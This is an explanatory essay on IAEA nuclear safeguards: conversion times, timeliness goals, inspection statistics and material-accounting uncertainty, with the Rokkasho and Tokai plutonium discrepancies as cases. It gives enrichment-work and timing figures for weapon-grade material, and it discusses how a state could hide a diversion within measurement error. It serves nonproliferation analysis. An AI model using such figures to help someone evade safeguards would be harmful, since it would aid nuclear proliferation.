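Fresh reactor fuel needs much less work because the fuel supplier has already done most of it. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Fuel enriched to 4% has 24, and weapon-grade uranium, at 93.5%, has fewer than one. Enriching natural uranium to 4% therefore removes over 80% of the unwanted atoms, even though the enrichment rises by only about three percentage points. This count is only a rough guide to the enrichment work.

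Cochran's saving of more than 80% comes from comparing the first and last rows, 5,422 SWU and 894 SWU. Part of that saving comes from leaving much more uranium-235 in the tails in the last row, which wastes material but reduces the enrichment work. With tails at 0.25% in both cases, starting from reactor fuel saves about 67%. If the state also leaves 0.5% in the tails when starting from natural uranium, the saving is about 78%. Gilinsky and colleagues similarly estimate that a state using low enriched uranium could use a secret plant one-fifth the size of one starting from natural uranium.

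These figures can be converted into times for a particular plant. Miller, in a passage that Cochran quotes, uses the example of a small centrifuge plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. Centrifuges separate uranium isotopes in a gas by spinning it at high speed. If it ran perfectly, the plant would need about 13 months to do the work in the first row of the table, a little over four months for the third row and about two months for the last. The first two times are close to the upper and lower ends, respectively, of the IAEA's 3–12 month range. All three exclude the time needed to turn fuel into gas beforehand and to make metal components afterwards.

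A plant with twice the capacity would halve each of these times. The IAEA's table has no entry for capacity, so the estimate for low enriched uranium is much less definite than the one for metal. Cochran concludes that the conversion time for a state with a small secret enrichment plant could range from weeks to months, depending on the plant's size and technology. He accepts three months as a reasonable lower end in general but considers twelve months too generous.

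Large commercial plants can be much faster still. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) considers a plant able to fuel about 30 large reactors. If the operator converted one of its eight units to make weapon-grade uranium and kept the other seven producing reactor-grade uranium, the plant could produce 17 SQ in a month. This figure assumes a stock of about ten days' earlier production and excludes the time needed to rearrange the plant.

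Goldston and colleagues caution that their scenarios give only a qualitative sense of the problem. They also count enriched uranium in gas form, not finished metal parts, so the state would still need the IAEA's 1–3 weeks to convert a pure compound into components. Even so, the first SQ would take weeks once the plant was ready, well below the three-month lower end. A state with a commercial plant belongs in a faster row, and for a more worrying reason than a state with a secret one: it already has the capacity, quite legally. (Breakout time, which measures how soon a state could produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb, takes a country's actual stocks and plants into account.)

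### Whether the table is out of date

The rows for metal and pure compounds have aged well. Shaping metal took days in 1945, and the IAEA's estimate is still in days.

Enrichment has changed much more. In 1980 the IAEA was only just beginning to inspect enrichment plants and had no experience of safeguarding them. Many of the older plants used gaseous diffusion, which needs far more energy and space than centrifuges. According to Miller, quoted by Cochran, a diffusion plant typically takes months to reach full production after a change of product, while a centrifuge plant takes hours. An estimate of about a year was easier to defend when this step alone could take months. The IAEA's change to 3–12 months fits the spread of centrifuges, but the new range still does not cover the fastest cases.

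AI could also affect the table. Allison and Herzog expect language models to replace some of the practical know-how that weapons programmes have depended on, by guiding less experienced people through design and manufacture. They also think AI could help design enrichment plants, and 3D printing could reduce the need for conspicuous factories. But they expect limits, because "material throughput and physics impose hard stops".

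Much of the work that AI might speed up is preparation, but the times in the table are for states that have already finished preparing. AI could therefore help more countries reach that point without changing the 7–10 day figure for metal. For low enriched uranium, it could also change the estimate itself if it helped states build larger or more efficient enrichment plants.

Allison and Herzog modelled the chance that at least one secret weapons effort would go undetected over ten years, not conversion times. With detection improving at roughly its recent pace, the chance was 16% if AI progress levelled off and 33% if it was very rapid. It reached 76% when they also assumed that better concealment would tempt more states to try. The inputs are judgements about how quickly concealment and detection will improve, so the direction of the result is more informative than the percentages. They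 also cite Montgomery, a more sceptical researcher, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already in wide commercial use, so many states probably have people who know how to apply it.

The IAEA has dealt with some of these problems without rewriting the table. In its newer state-level analyses, it considers each country's nuclear plants and technical capabilities, so inspectors can in principle allow for a commercial enrichment plant or a declared reprocessing plant. The older Safeguards Criteria use the table's conversion times for every state. Larrimore, a retired IAEA official who helped write the Criteria, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* pointing out in 2023 that the agency still applied them, for example in countries whose safeguards agreements cover only specified items. Larrimore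 thinks the Criteria suit states that intend to keep their promises but are not enough for cases like Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

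## Timeliness goals: how soon a diversion must be found

A conversion time is an estimate of how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into weapon components. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA wrote that the detection time, the longest acceptable delay before inspectors find a diversion, should roughly match the conversion time. If a state could turn spent fuel into weapon components in one to three months, inspectors should discover that spent fuel is missing within about the same period.

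The IAEA then set a target detection time, or timeliness goal, for each category of material:

- one month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium or fresh high enriched uranium
- three months for irradiated direct-use material, such as the plutonium in spent fuel
- one year for indirect-use material, such as natural or low enriched uranium

The timeliness goals use fewer categories than the table of conversion times. Metal and pure compounds have separate rows in that table, but they share the one-month goal because both are unirradiated direct-use material. That goal is longer than any conversion time the table gives for such material. For irradiated direct-use material and indirect-use material, the goal equals the longest conversion time in the IAEA's range for each.

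### From a goal to an inspection schedule

Inspectors who rely on visits alone must come at least twelve times a year to meet a one-month goal, four times for a three-month goal and once for a one-year goal. Where a plant holds several categories of material, the most urgent one determines how often they visit. At a power reactor that runs on low enriched uranium, the fresh fuel needs one check a year, but the spent fuel in the pond needs one every three months. If the operator also stores fresh mixed oxide fuel, which contains unirradiated plutonium, inspectors must check that fuel every month.

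The IAEA's inspection goal for each plant has a timeliness component and a quantity component. For the timeliness component, inspectors make enough periodic checks to conclude that there was no abrupt diversion during the calendar year, meaning that nobody removed one SQ or more in a short time. The quantity component applies to the whole accounting period, so it also covers protracted diversion.

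A one-month timeliness goal does not mean that inspectors will discover every diversion within a month. Suppose someone at a plant removes 700 grams of plutonium every month. After a year they have 8.4 kilograms, which is more than one SQ. The monthly checks are meant to find the sudden loss of a full SQ, so they may well miss each small removal. The annual balance should reveal the total, but by then the first 700 grams will have been missing for almost a year. The state could also convert each batch as it arrived, as Los Alamos did in 1945, and would have only the last batch left to shape when the total reached one SQ.

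In 2001 the IAEA counted an inspection goal as fully attained only if, as well as carrying out the inspections, it had resolved in a timely manner every anomaly involving one SQ or more. An anomaly is an unusual finding that might point to a diversion, such as a broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in. Inspectors who find a broken seal on time still have to establish whether anything is missing.

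### The gap for metal

The mismatch is clearest for metal. Suppose a state can turn metal into finished components in 10 days, and inspectors visit every 30 days and never overlook a loss. If the state takes the metal just after a visit, it will finish the components 20 days before the inspectors discover the loss.

If the state acted at a random moment instead, the wait until the next visit could be anything from 0 to 30 days, with equal probability. Inspectors would arrive in time only if the wait was 10 days or less, which happens a third of the time. More generally, if conversion takes *C* days and inspectors come every *T* days, the chance that they arrive before the state has finished is *C*/*T*, or 100% if *C* is longer than *T*. Applying this to the IAEA's figures gives the following results:

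| Material | Conversion time | Interval between visits | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, metal | 7–10 days | 30 days | 23–33% |
| Direct-use, compounds, mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks | 30 days | 23–70% |
| Direct-use, irradiated | 1–3 months | 3 months | 33–100% |
| Indirect-use | 3–12 months | 12 months | 25–100% |

These percentages overstate the chance of timely discovery because they are based on a diversion at a random time. A government that knew the inspection schedule would divert material just after a visit. Inspectors would then have no chance of discovering the diversion in time if conversion took less time than the interval between visits. It always does for unirradiated direct-use material, and it does for the other categories if the state works faster than the slowest estimate.

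If visits are unpredictable, the state can no longer improve its odds of avoiding one by choosing the right day. With a one-in-thirty chance of a visit on any given day, inspectors still come about once a month on average. The chance of at least one visit during a 10-day conversion is 1 − (29/30)^10, or about 29%, which is slightly lower than a third.

Inspectors on a fixed schedule would have to come every 10 days, or about 37 times a year instead of 12, to be sure of arriving before a 10-day conversion ended. Even then they might find the loss on the last day, leaving other states no time to respond.

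A late discovery still has some value. Knowing that inspectors are likely to expose it within a month may deter a government that fears the consequences. The state would also still have to assemble the weapon, since conversion time ends with the metal components. But a visit on day 30 would not deter a state that is willing to be caught once it has the components.

Cochran calls the one-month goal "puzzling" because he considers the IAEA's own estimate of 7–10 days for metal reasonable. He recommends setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion range, which would mean about a week for metal and pure compounds. But he does not think this would solve the problem, because a week is too short for IAEA staff to report to the Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the Security Council.

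He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold one SQ of unirradiated direct-use material as metal or in compounds, or to have enrichment plants or any reprocessing plant of pilot scale or larger. This follows if timely warning is a strict requirement, since no inspection schedule could provide it for these materials. But the NPT permits all of this, so governments would have to agree to new restrictions, which the IAEA cannot impose by changing its inspection goals.

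### Why the goal is a month

Cost is part of the explanation. Visiting every store of unirradiated direct-use material every 10 days would roughly triple the number of visits, and the IAEA has had trouble affording even the existing schedule. According to Cochran, limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, also finds that the IAEA lacks the resources to meet its goals at every facility. He values the goals for their clarity, but they also apply to hundreds of facilities that pose very little risk.

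Safeguards agreements also limit how intrusive inspections can be. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to avoid "undue interference" in a state's peaceful nuclear activities and the operation of its plants. It also directs the IAEA to concentrate on material that a state could readily use in a weapon and to minimise checks on other material. Larrimore recalls that countries with large nuclear industries felt over-inspected under the Safeguards Criteria and kept pressing for more efficiency.

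Seals and cameras reduce the need for visits, but how much they shorten the detection time depends on how soon the IAEA sees the evidence. If an inspector has to collect the recordings in person, a removal on day 2 still goes unnoticed until the visit on day 30. Equipment that sends its data to IAEA headquarters can reveal the removal much sooner. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency began remote monitoring in 1999 and had 278 systems running at 123 facilities by the end of 2013. Remote monitoring still depends on the state's cooperation, and an inspector may have to visit to find out what a suspicious image means.

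By 2014 the IAEA also had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities and for short-notice inspections at 46. At plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or high enriched uranium, INFCIRC/153 allows continuous inspection, so inspectors can follow the main operations as they happen. The 20-day gap therefore matters most at smaller stores that inspectors visit once a month and do not monitor remotely.

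The IAEA does not rely on the timeliness goal alone at enrichment plants. The goal for low enriched uranium is one year, which would be far too long for a centrifuge plant that could make weapon-grade uranium within weeks. Inspectors visited such plants monthly, according to Miller, as quoted by Cochran. They can also enter the centrifuge halls at short notice. Since 1995 they have sampled particles from surfaces there, which has made the production of high enriched uranium much easier to detect.

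Miller also identified a remaining weakness, which was that the IAEA could not at the time verify how much enrichment work a plant could do. An operator could understate the plant's capacity, then bring in undeclared uranium between inspections and produce extra low enriched uranium. Starting from this material would let a secret enrichment plant produce weapons-grade uranium sooner.

### Iraq and undeclared programmes

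The time in all of these goals starts when declared material is diverted. If a state builds a weapons programme from material and plants it never declared, there may be no diversion to count from.

Before 1991, few experts considered a separate secret programme the main danger. According to Carlson, Bragin and colleagues, in *Nuclear Safeguards as an Evolutionary System*, the common view was that such a programme would be too large and difficult for most states. The IAEA was not expected to look for undeclared activities unless a diversion pointed to them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq had gone with a secret programme while under safeguards. More frequent visits to the declared plants would not have solved this problem, because inspectors were not looking for plants that Iraq had left off its list.

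The IAEA already had a legal basis for a wider search. As Bytchkov and Carlson explain, paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 applies safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. But the IAEA had taken its working objective from paragraph 28, which it read as covering only declared material. In countries that declared little or no nuclear material and had a special protocol to that effect, the IAEA carried out no inspections and drew no conclusions.

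Larrimore recalls that Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, said after the discovery that the agency needed more information and more access. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. In 1995 its Board approved the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors were entitled to visit. The measures that needed new legal authority became the Additional Protocol of 1997.

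A state with an Additional Protocol has to tell the IAEA about more of its activities, including uranium mining, some research on the fuel cycle, and exports of specified equipment and materials such as nuclear-grade graphite. Inspectors also get "complementary access" to places beyond those they see on routine inspections. The added information and access, together with satellite images and published sources, help the IAEA check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

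Each state decides whether to adopt the Additional Protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 31 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. For these states, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities.

### Longer goals under integrated safeguards

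For a state that has both agreements, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities, but only if it finds no sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants, or undeclared material or activities. The IAEA first drew this conclusion in 1999. By the end of 2022 it had done so for 74 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

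Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion about a state, it can move that state to integrated safeguards and may then check some declared plants less often. A state needs every step of a route to a weapon, so if inspectors are confident that it has no secret reprocessing plant, they can check its spent fuel less urgently.

According to Larrimore, the IAEA has kept its 1970s timeliness goals for 40 years with one exception. Under integrated safeguards, it extended the goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year, on the assumption that it would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. At a reactor with no other urgent material, the change can reduce visits from four a year to one.

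The new goal depends heavily on that assumption. A state that started without a reprocessing plant might need roughly five to seven months to finish its components, well short of a year, based on the 1977 Oak Ridge estimates plus the IAEA's time for shaping metal. The longer goal is therefore safe only if someone notices the plant during construction or earlier preparations. If the IAEA wrongly concludes that a state has no secret plant, it will also check that state's spent fuel less often.

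### Planning around routes to a weapon

Integrated safeguards still relied mainly on an adjusted version of the Safeguards Criteria. The IAEA went further with the state-level concept, a term it first used in its annual safeguards report for 2004. Inspectors now consider a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole and prepare a plan, called a state-level approach, for that country.

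For states with comprehensive agreements, the plan starts from an acquisition path analysis. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one SQ of weapon-usable metal. In 2014 the IAEA gave the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One path to separated plutonium would have four steps:

1. Divert uranium from the conversion plant.
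2. Secretly make the uranium into targets, which are pieces of material to place in a reactor.
3. Irradiate the targets in the research reactor to produce plutonium.
4. Reprocess the targets at a secret site.

The IAEA sets a technical objective for detecting each step, ranks the objectives by priority, and chooses how often and how thoroughly to check for each one. Material accounts help mainly with detecting the first step. To detect the second and fourth, inspectors must search for undeclared work, and to detect the third, they must check how the operator is using the reactor. Inspectors who miss one step may still detect the attempt by noticing another.

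The analysis can also justify fewer checks. Bytchkov and Carlson give the example of an ordinary power reactor. The Safeguards Criteria require the IAEA to close the material balance every 12 months, but operators usually refuel such a reactor less often, and refuelling is the most efficient time to close the balance. Under a state-level approach, the IAEA may wait until then if it is satisfied with its checks on the state's ability to carry out the other steps, such as making targets or separating plutonium.

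### Two definitions of detection time

These changes led the IAEA to redefine detection time. In 2001 it was the longest time allowed between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 glossary defines it as an estimate of how long inspectors have to notice one step on an acquisition path, and gives the time from diversion to the end of the path as an example.

The two definitions refer to different quantities in the buffer condition, *D* + *R* < *C*. The 2001 detection time is a limit on *D*, the time inspectors take to find a diversion. The 2022 detection time is much closer to *C*, because it measures how long the state still needs to finish. A shorter detection time therefore meant stricter inspections under the old definition, but under the new one it means that inspectors have less time to find a diversion.

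The new definition also applies to steps other than diversion. In the research reactor example, the time available to detect the diversion of uranium includes the time the state needs to make, irradiate and reprocess the targets. The time available to detect the reprocessing is much shorter because reprocessing comes near the end of the path. Inspectors could therefore check the conversion plant less often than under the old assumptions, as long as they are right about which steps the state has yet to complete.

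Neither definition sets aside time for a response.

The chapter on safeguards concepts in the 2022 glossary has no entry for timeliness goals and does not list the fixed periods of one month, three months and one year, but the IAEA has not necessarily abolished them. The chapter still includes the timeliness component of the inspection goal, and the IAEA explains there that it uses conversion times to determine timely detection requirements under the Safeguards Criteria. In 2014 the IAEA listed the three periods as the Criteria's timeliness goals. The IAEA still plans safeguards mainly from the Criteria for countries without a state-level approach, so the fixed goals presumably still apply there.

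### The dispute over treating states differently

Writing a plan for each state, instead of applying the same goals to all, requires the IAEA to decide how states differ. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, several governments objected in 2012 that the Board of Governors had never properly reviewed or approved the state-level concept. The IAEA published an explanation in 2013, but some governments still worried that the plans might discriminate between states or allow political judgements to replace technical ones.

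The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 and then issued the supplementary document, in which it promised to use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. The analysis would identify what a state could technically do, without judging whether it intended to. The IAEA also stated that the concept gave neither the agency nor the states new rights or obligations. Later that year its General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, welcomed the clarifications.

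The 2022 glossary limits the IAEA to six factors when it tailors safeguards to a state:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
- the state's fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the capabilities of its national or regional accounting system
- whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as random inspections at short notice
- how well the state cooperates with the IAEA
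- the IAEA's past experience in the state

Most of these factors are matters of record. Cooperation is more open to disagreement, though the IAEA gives examples that people can check, such as whether a state sends its reports on time. It is harder to decide how many inspections these facts justify. Anyone can check a one-month goal against a record of visits, but a state-level approach is an internal IAEA document, so other governments have to trust that the agency has applied the factors evenly.

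The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2017) points out that the guidelines for integrated safeguards still require minimum quantity and timeliness goals for both facilities and states. But the IAEA no longer includes the results in its annual safeguards report, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the newer system detects diversions as quickly as the IAEA intends.

The case for tailoring is still reasonable, because under uniform rules the IAEA devotes much of its effort to low-risk plants in countries that have given it extensive access, which leaves less for searching elsewhere. Larrimore, who helped plan the newer system, describes its guiding principle as "differentiation without discrimination". The argument continued after the 2014 compromise. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation,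 aimed to remove "toxic elements of the debate", including challenges to the IAEA's objectivity.

The old and new systems now exist side by side. By August 2014 the IAEA had state-level approaches for 53 states, all under integrated safeguards, and it planned to update these and write more. It still applies the Safeguards Criteria in some other states, such as India, Israel and Pakistan. The acceptable interval between checks on the same kind of material can therefore differ between countries.

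The IAEA has found it harder to set a timeliness goal for undeclared activities. Larrimore reports that when the state-level concept was new, critics asked how often the IAEA should evaluate the evidence for secret plants and whether it had a legal basis for setting deadlines. He suggested aiming for "early warning" of a state developing the ability to make nuclear weapons. But if a programme uses only undeclared material, inspectors have no diversion to count the days from, and the programme may have been running for years before they find the first sign of it.

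## Detection probability, false alarms and measurement error

The timeliness calculations assumed that inspectors never overlook a loss. In practice, inspectors check only some of the items in a store and their instruments are never exact, so they can arrive on time and still miss a diversion or suspect one that never happened.

The chance that inspectors miss a diversion of a given size is β, so the detection probability is 1 − β. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has diverted any. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA counted a detection probability of 90% as "high" and 20% as "low", and it usually set α at 5% or less. By 2022, the IAEA also listed a medium level of 50% and gave 1% as a typical value for α.

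With the same instruments, inspectors can catch more diversions only by raising alarms over smaller discrepancies, which also puts more honest operators under suspicion. Suppose they test the accounts of 1,001 plants, one of which has lost material to a diversion. With a false alarm probability (α) of 5% and a detection probability of 90%, they should expect about 50 false alarms and probably one real one, and they would have to investigate them all to find the diversion. With α at 1%, they would have only about 10 false alarms but would be more likely to miss the diversion.

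SAGSI recommended a detection probability of 90–95% with a false alarm rate below 5%. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) explain in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that false alarms interrupt work at the plant, and that operators who get too many may start to ignore the alarms or even switch off the detection system. Inspectors can raise the detection probability and lower the false alarm rate at the same time only by checking more items or measuring more accurately.

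### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wants one SQ, or 8 kilograms, has to empty four of them. The inspectors pick cans at random, and opening a can always reveals whether it is empty.

If they check a fraction *n*/*N* of the cans, each empty can escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *d* empty cans escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's formula:

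*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

For a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, β is 0.1 and *n* is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 87.5. The inspectors therefore check 88 cans. (The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 87.) The number depends heavily on how much each can holds:

| Plutonium per can | Cans missing in one SQ | Checks for a 20% chance | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
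|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 11 | 32 | 88 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 6 | 17 | 51 |

Small cans make the inspectors' job easier because a state has to empty more of them to divert the same amount of material. The same arithmetic applies to any set of countable objects, including AI chips.

The table also shows why a check with a 20% chance of detection can be useful. Inspectors who check a fresh random sample of 11 cans every month have a 93% chance of finding the loss within twelve visits, as long as the empty cans stay empty. But they have only a 20% chance of finding it on the first visit, so this schedule does badly against a one-month timeliness goal.

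A state could instead remove 40 grams from each of the 200 cans, which again adds up to 8 kilograms. Every can would then be short by 2%, and detection would depend on whether the inspectors' instruments could measure so small a difference. If a single measurement is typically off by 4%, measuring one can would reveal very little. Averaging the measurements of 88 cans would reduce a random error of 4% to about 0.4%, which is small enough for inspectors to detect a 2% shortage. But some errors are systematic, meaning they are the same every time. An instrument that reads 2% too high on every can would hide the shortage, however many cans the inspectors measured.

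### Material unaccounted for

Plants that process powders and liquids have the same problem on a larger scale. Their operators calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) as follows:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 940. According to its books, 360 kilograms should be left. If the operator finds only 354, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kilograms.

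For items such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. The books carry the same plutonium figure for an assembly as long as it stays intact, so any error in that figure cancels out. Inspectors only have to count the assemblies and check that they are genuine. Any difference between the count and the books means someone has made a mistake or an assembly is missing.

The IAEA expects a nonzero MUF for bulk material even when nobody has diverted any. Operators calculate the plutonium in a tank from the volume of liquid and the concentration in a small sample, and both measurements have errors. Some powder sticks to equipment, where it is hard to measure, and some plutonium leaves with the waste. The MUF can also be negative, meaning the operator has found more material than the records show. According to CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*, one Japanese reprocessing plant had 0.6 kilograms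 more plutonium that year than it should have had. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, took such figures as a sign that the accounting system has limits.

A state can try to hide a diversion in this uncertainty. It could remove 6 kilograms, report the remaining stock accurately and hope that inspectors blame the MUF on measurement error. Or it could falsify the closing stock so that the accounts balance. Inspectors would then have to detect the false figure by comparing their own measurements with the operator's.

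The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects in a plant's material balance, as a percentage of the material that passes through. The figure is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. It is much higher for stored scrap (4%) and stored waste (25%). These figures are standard deviations, so if no material has been diverted, a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) should be within one standard deviation of zero about two-thirds of the time and within two about 95% of the time.

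### A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes a year

Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. An accounting uncertainty of 0.5–1% of that is 40–80 kilograms, or 5–10 SQ. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, made the same calculation in 2009 using 1%. In 2006 she had acknowledged that the system could not come close to detecting one SQ, even with an uncertainty of 0.7–0.8%.

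How large a diversion would inspectors find? Let σ be the standard deviation of the MUF. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors should raise the alarm only when the MUF is more than 1.645σ above zero. To have a 95% chance of triggering that alarm, a diversion has to be another 1.645σ larger. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore

*M* = 3.29 × σ

With σ at 80 kilograms, the smallest loss the plant could detect with the required confidence is 263 kilograms, or about 33 SQ. Marvin Miller calculated 246 kilograms for Rokkasho in 1990, which implies a slightly lower plutonium throughput. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with the same confidence, the plant would need a σ of 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03% of its annual plutonium throughput, which is 33 times better than the IAEA's standard.

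The formula also gives the chance of detecting the loss of a single SQ. These results assume one balance a year, normally distributed errors and a false alarm probability of 5%:

| Spent fuel per year | Uncertainty | σ | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tonnes | 0.5% | 4 kg | 64% |
| 80 tonnes | 1% | 8 kg | 26% |
| 800 tonnes | 0.5% | 40 kg | 7% |
| 800 tonnes | 1% | 80 kg | 6% |

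At the large plant, the annual balance is almost useless for detecting a diversion of one SQ. The alarm would go off in 6% of years with such a diversion and in 5% of years without one. Pellaud was right that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, but here that chance is barely higher than the false alarm rate. A quantity goal means little if the measurement error is several times larger than the quantity. Lowering the SQ, as critics have proposed, would not make the balance more sensitive.

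Cochran estimated that a state with a plant of this size could divert one SQ in about a month without detection.

For a time, the IAEA responded by using a more modest target, the "accountancy verification goal", which it based on what instruments at a given plant could detect. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the term had disappeared from the Safeguards Criteria by 1991. Edwin Lyman, who wrote that paper in 2005, suggested that the IAEA may have dropped it to conceal how poor the accounting was. He also noted that the expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1%, as it had been in 1990, and took this as a sign of little progress. But the IAEA set that standard in the 1970s as a level that plants could achieve in normal operation, so it may not reflect the best current practice. Johnson's figures for Rokkasho are somewhat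 better, but still far from 0.03%.

Lyman also argued that the IAEA should accept more false alarms, just as the public accepted stricter airport screening after September 2001. This could help at a small plant. At the 80-tonne plant with an uncertainty of 0.5%, inspectors could raise the detection probability from 64% to 90% by accepting false alarms in about 24% of years. At the 800-tonne plant with an uncertainty of 1%, they would have to accept false alarms in 88% of years, which would make the alarm useless.

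### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Two plants at Tokai in Japan have had large discrepancies. The first made mixed oxide fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operators noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures where they handled it. With help from Los Alamos, they built a system to measure this residue without taking the boxes apart, but its measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

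By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms. Even if all of it was residue, an uncertainty of 15% would be about 10 kilograms, more than one SQ. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA could not rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that at least one SQ had been diverted. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the plutonium and measure it directly, but the operator resisted.

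The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made the dispute public in May 1994. According to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994), the group asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. The operator replied that the plutonium was stuck in the production line. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported that Japanese officials insisted they knew where it was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the amount in April. The officials may well have been right about its location, but a measurement with a 15% error could not prove it.

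The operator then agreed to shut down the plant and recover the residue. It spent $100 million cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. The remaining discrepancy was larger than one SQ. The announcement came more than two years after the public disclosure, although the IAEA's timeliness goal for this material is one month.

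The second case was at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977. The discrepancy was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between the amount a sender declares and the amount a recipient measures. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly, so the sender's figure was an estimate of how much plutonium had formed in the fuel while it was in the reactor.

In 1996 the IAEA and Japan agreed that inspectors would take random samples of the plant's liquid waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the results the IAEA gave Japan in 1998 differed from the operator's declarations. While the plant was shut down between 1997 and 2000, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities worked on better ways to measure the plutonium in the waste.

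The public learned of the discrepancy on 28 January 2003. According to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003), Japan's science ministry told the country's Atomic Energy Commission about the shortfall but denied that anyone could have illicitly removed plutonium. The plant had extracted about 6.9 tonnes, so the missing 206 kilograms was nearly 3% of the expected total. That is about 25 SQ, or roughly one for every year since the plant opened.

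About two months later, the ministry revised the figure to 59 kilograms. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives its explanation for the other 147 kilograms:

- 106 kilograms had gone into the liquid waste
- 29 kilograms had decayed in storage
- 12 kilograms were probably stuck in the tubes that had held the fuel

The ministry said that the IAEA had endorsed these findings. The IAEA had already said in January that it remained confident nobody had diverted material from the plant.

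Kuperman and colleagues question how the ministry arrived at such precise figures, since the plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is hard to measure and the original amount was an estimate. The remaining 59 kilograms is about 0.8% of the expected total, which is within the IAEA's 1% standard for reprocessing, but it is still more than seven SQ.

The size of the discrepancy also reflects systematic error. The plant was small enough that a 1% uncertainty would have been only about 3 kilograms in an average year. Random errors would have partly cancelled out over 25 years, but the operator repeatedly underestimated the plutonium in the waste, so the shortfall kept growing.

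The innocent explanations are plausible in both cases, and neither case is evidence of a diversion. But establishing those explanations took years at both plants, in a country that cooperated with the IAEA. A state that wanted to delay an investigation could offer the same explanations.

When a mixed oxide fuel plant at Cadarache, France, closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kilograms of plutonium left in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, workers had recovered 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39.

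### More frequent balances, cameras and seals

Plants can reduce the error by closing the balance more often, which the industry calls near-real-time accounting. If the 800-tonne plant did this every week, about 154 kilograms of plutonium would pass through between balances, and a 1% uncertainty would be about 1.5 kilograms. Inspectors could then reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms. Miller similarly found that weekly inventories would allow inspectors to detect an abrupt diversion of one SQ.

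A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because the operator has to clean out the equipment and measure everything. Near-real-time accounting therefore relies on measuring plutonium while it is still in the tanks and pipes, which is less accurate. Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6% for one such system at Rokkasho. With 100 kilograms in process, the uncertainty would be 6 kilograms, four times the weekly figure above.

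Frequent balances are also less effective against protracted diversion. A state that took 8 kilograms over a year would remove only about 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly uncertainty. If the weekly errors were entirely random, they would partly cancel out. σ for the whole year would fall from 80 kilograms to about 11, and the chance of detecting the loss would rise from 6% to 18%. If the errors were entirely systematic, they would add up to 80 kilograms, and the chance of detection would stay at 6%.

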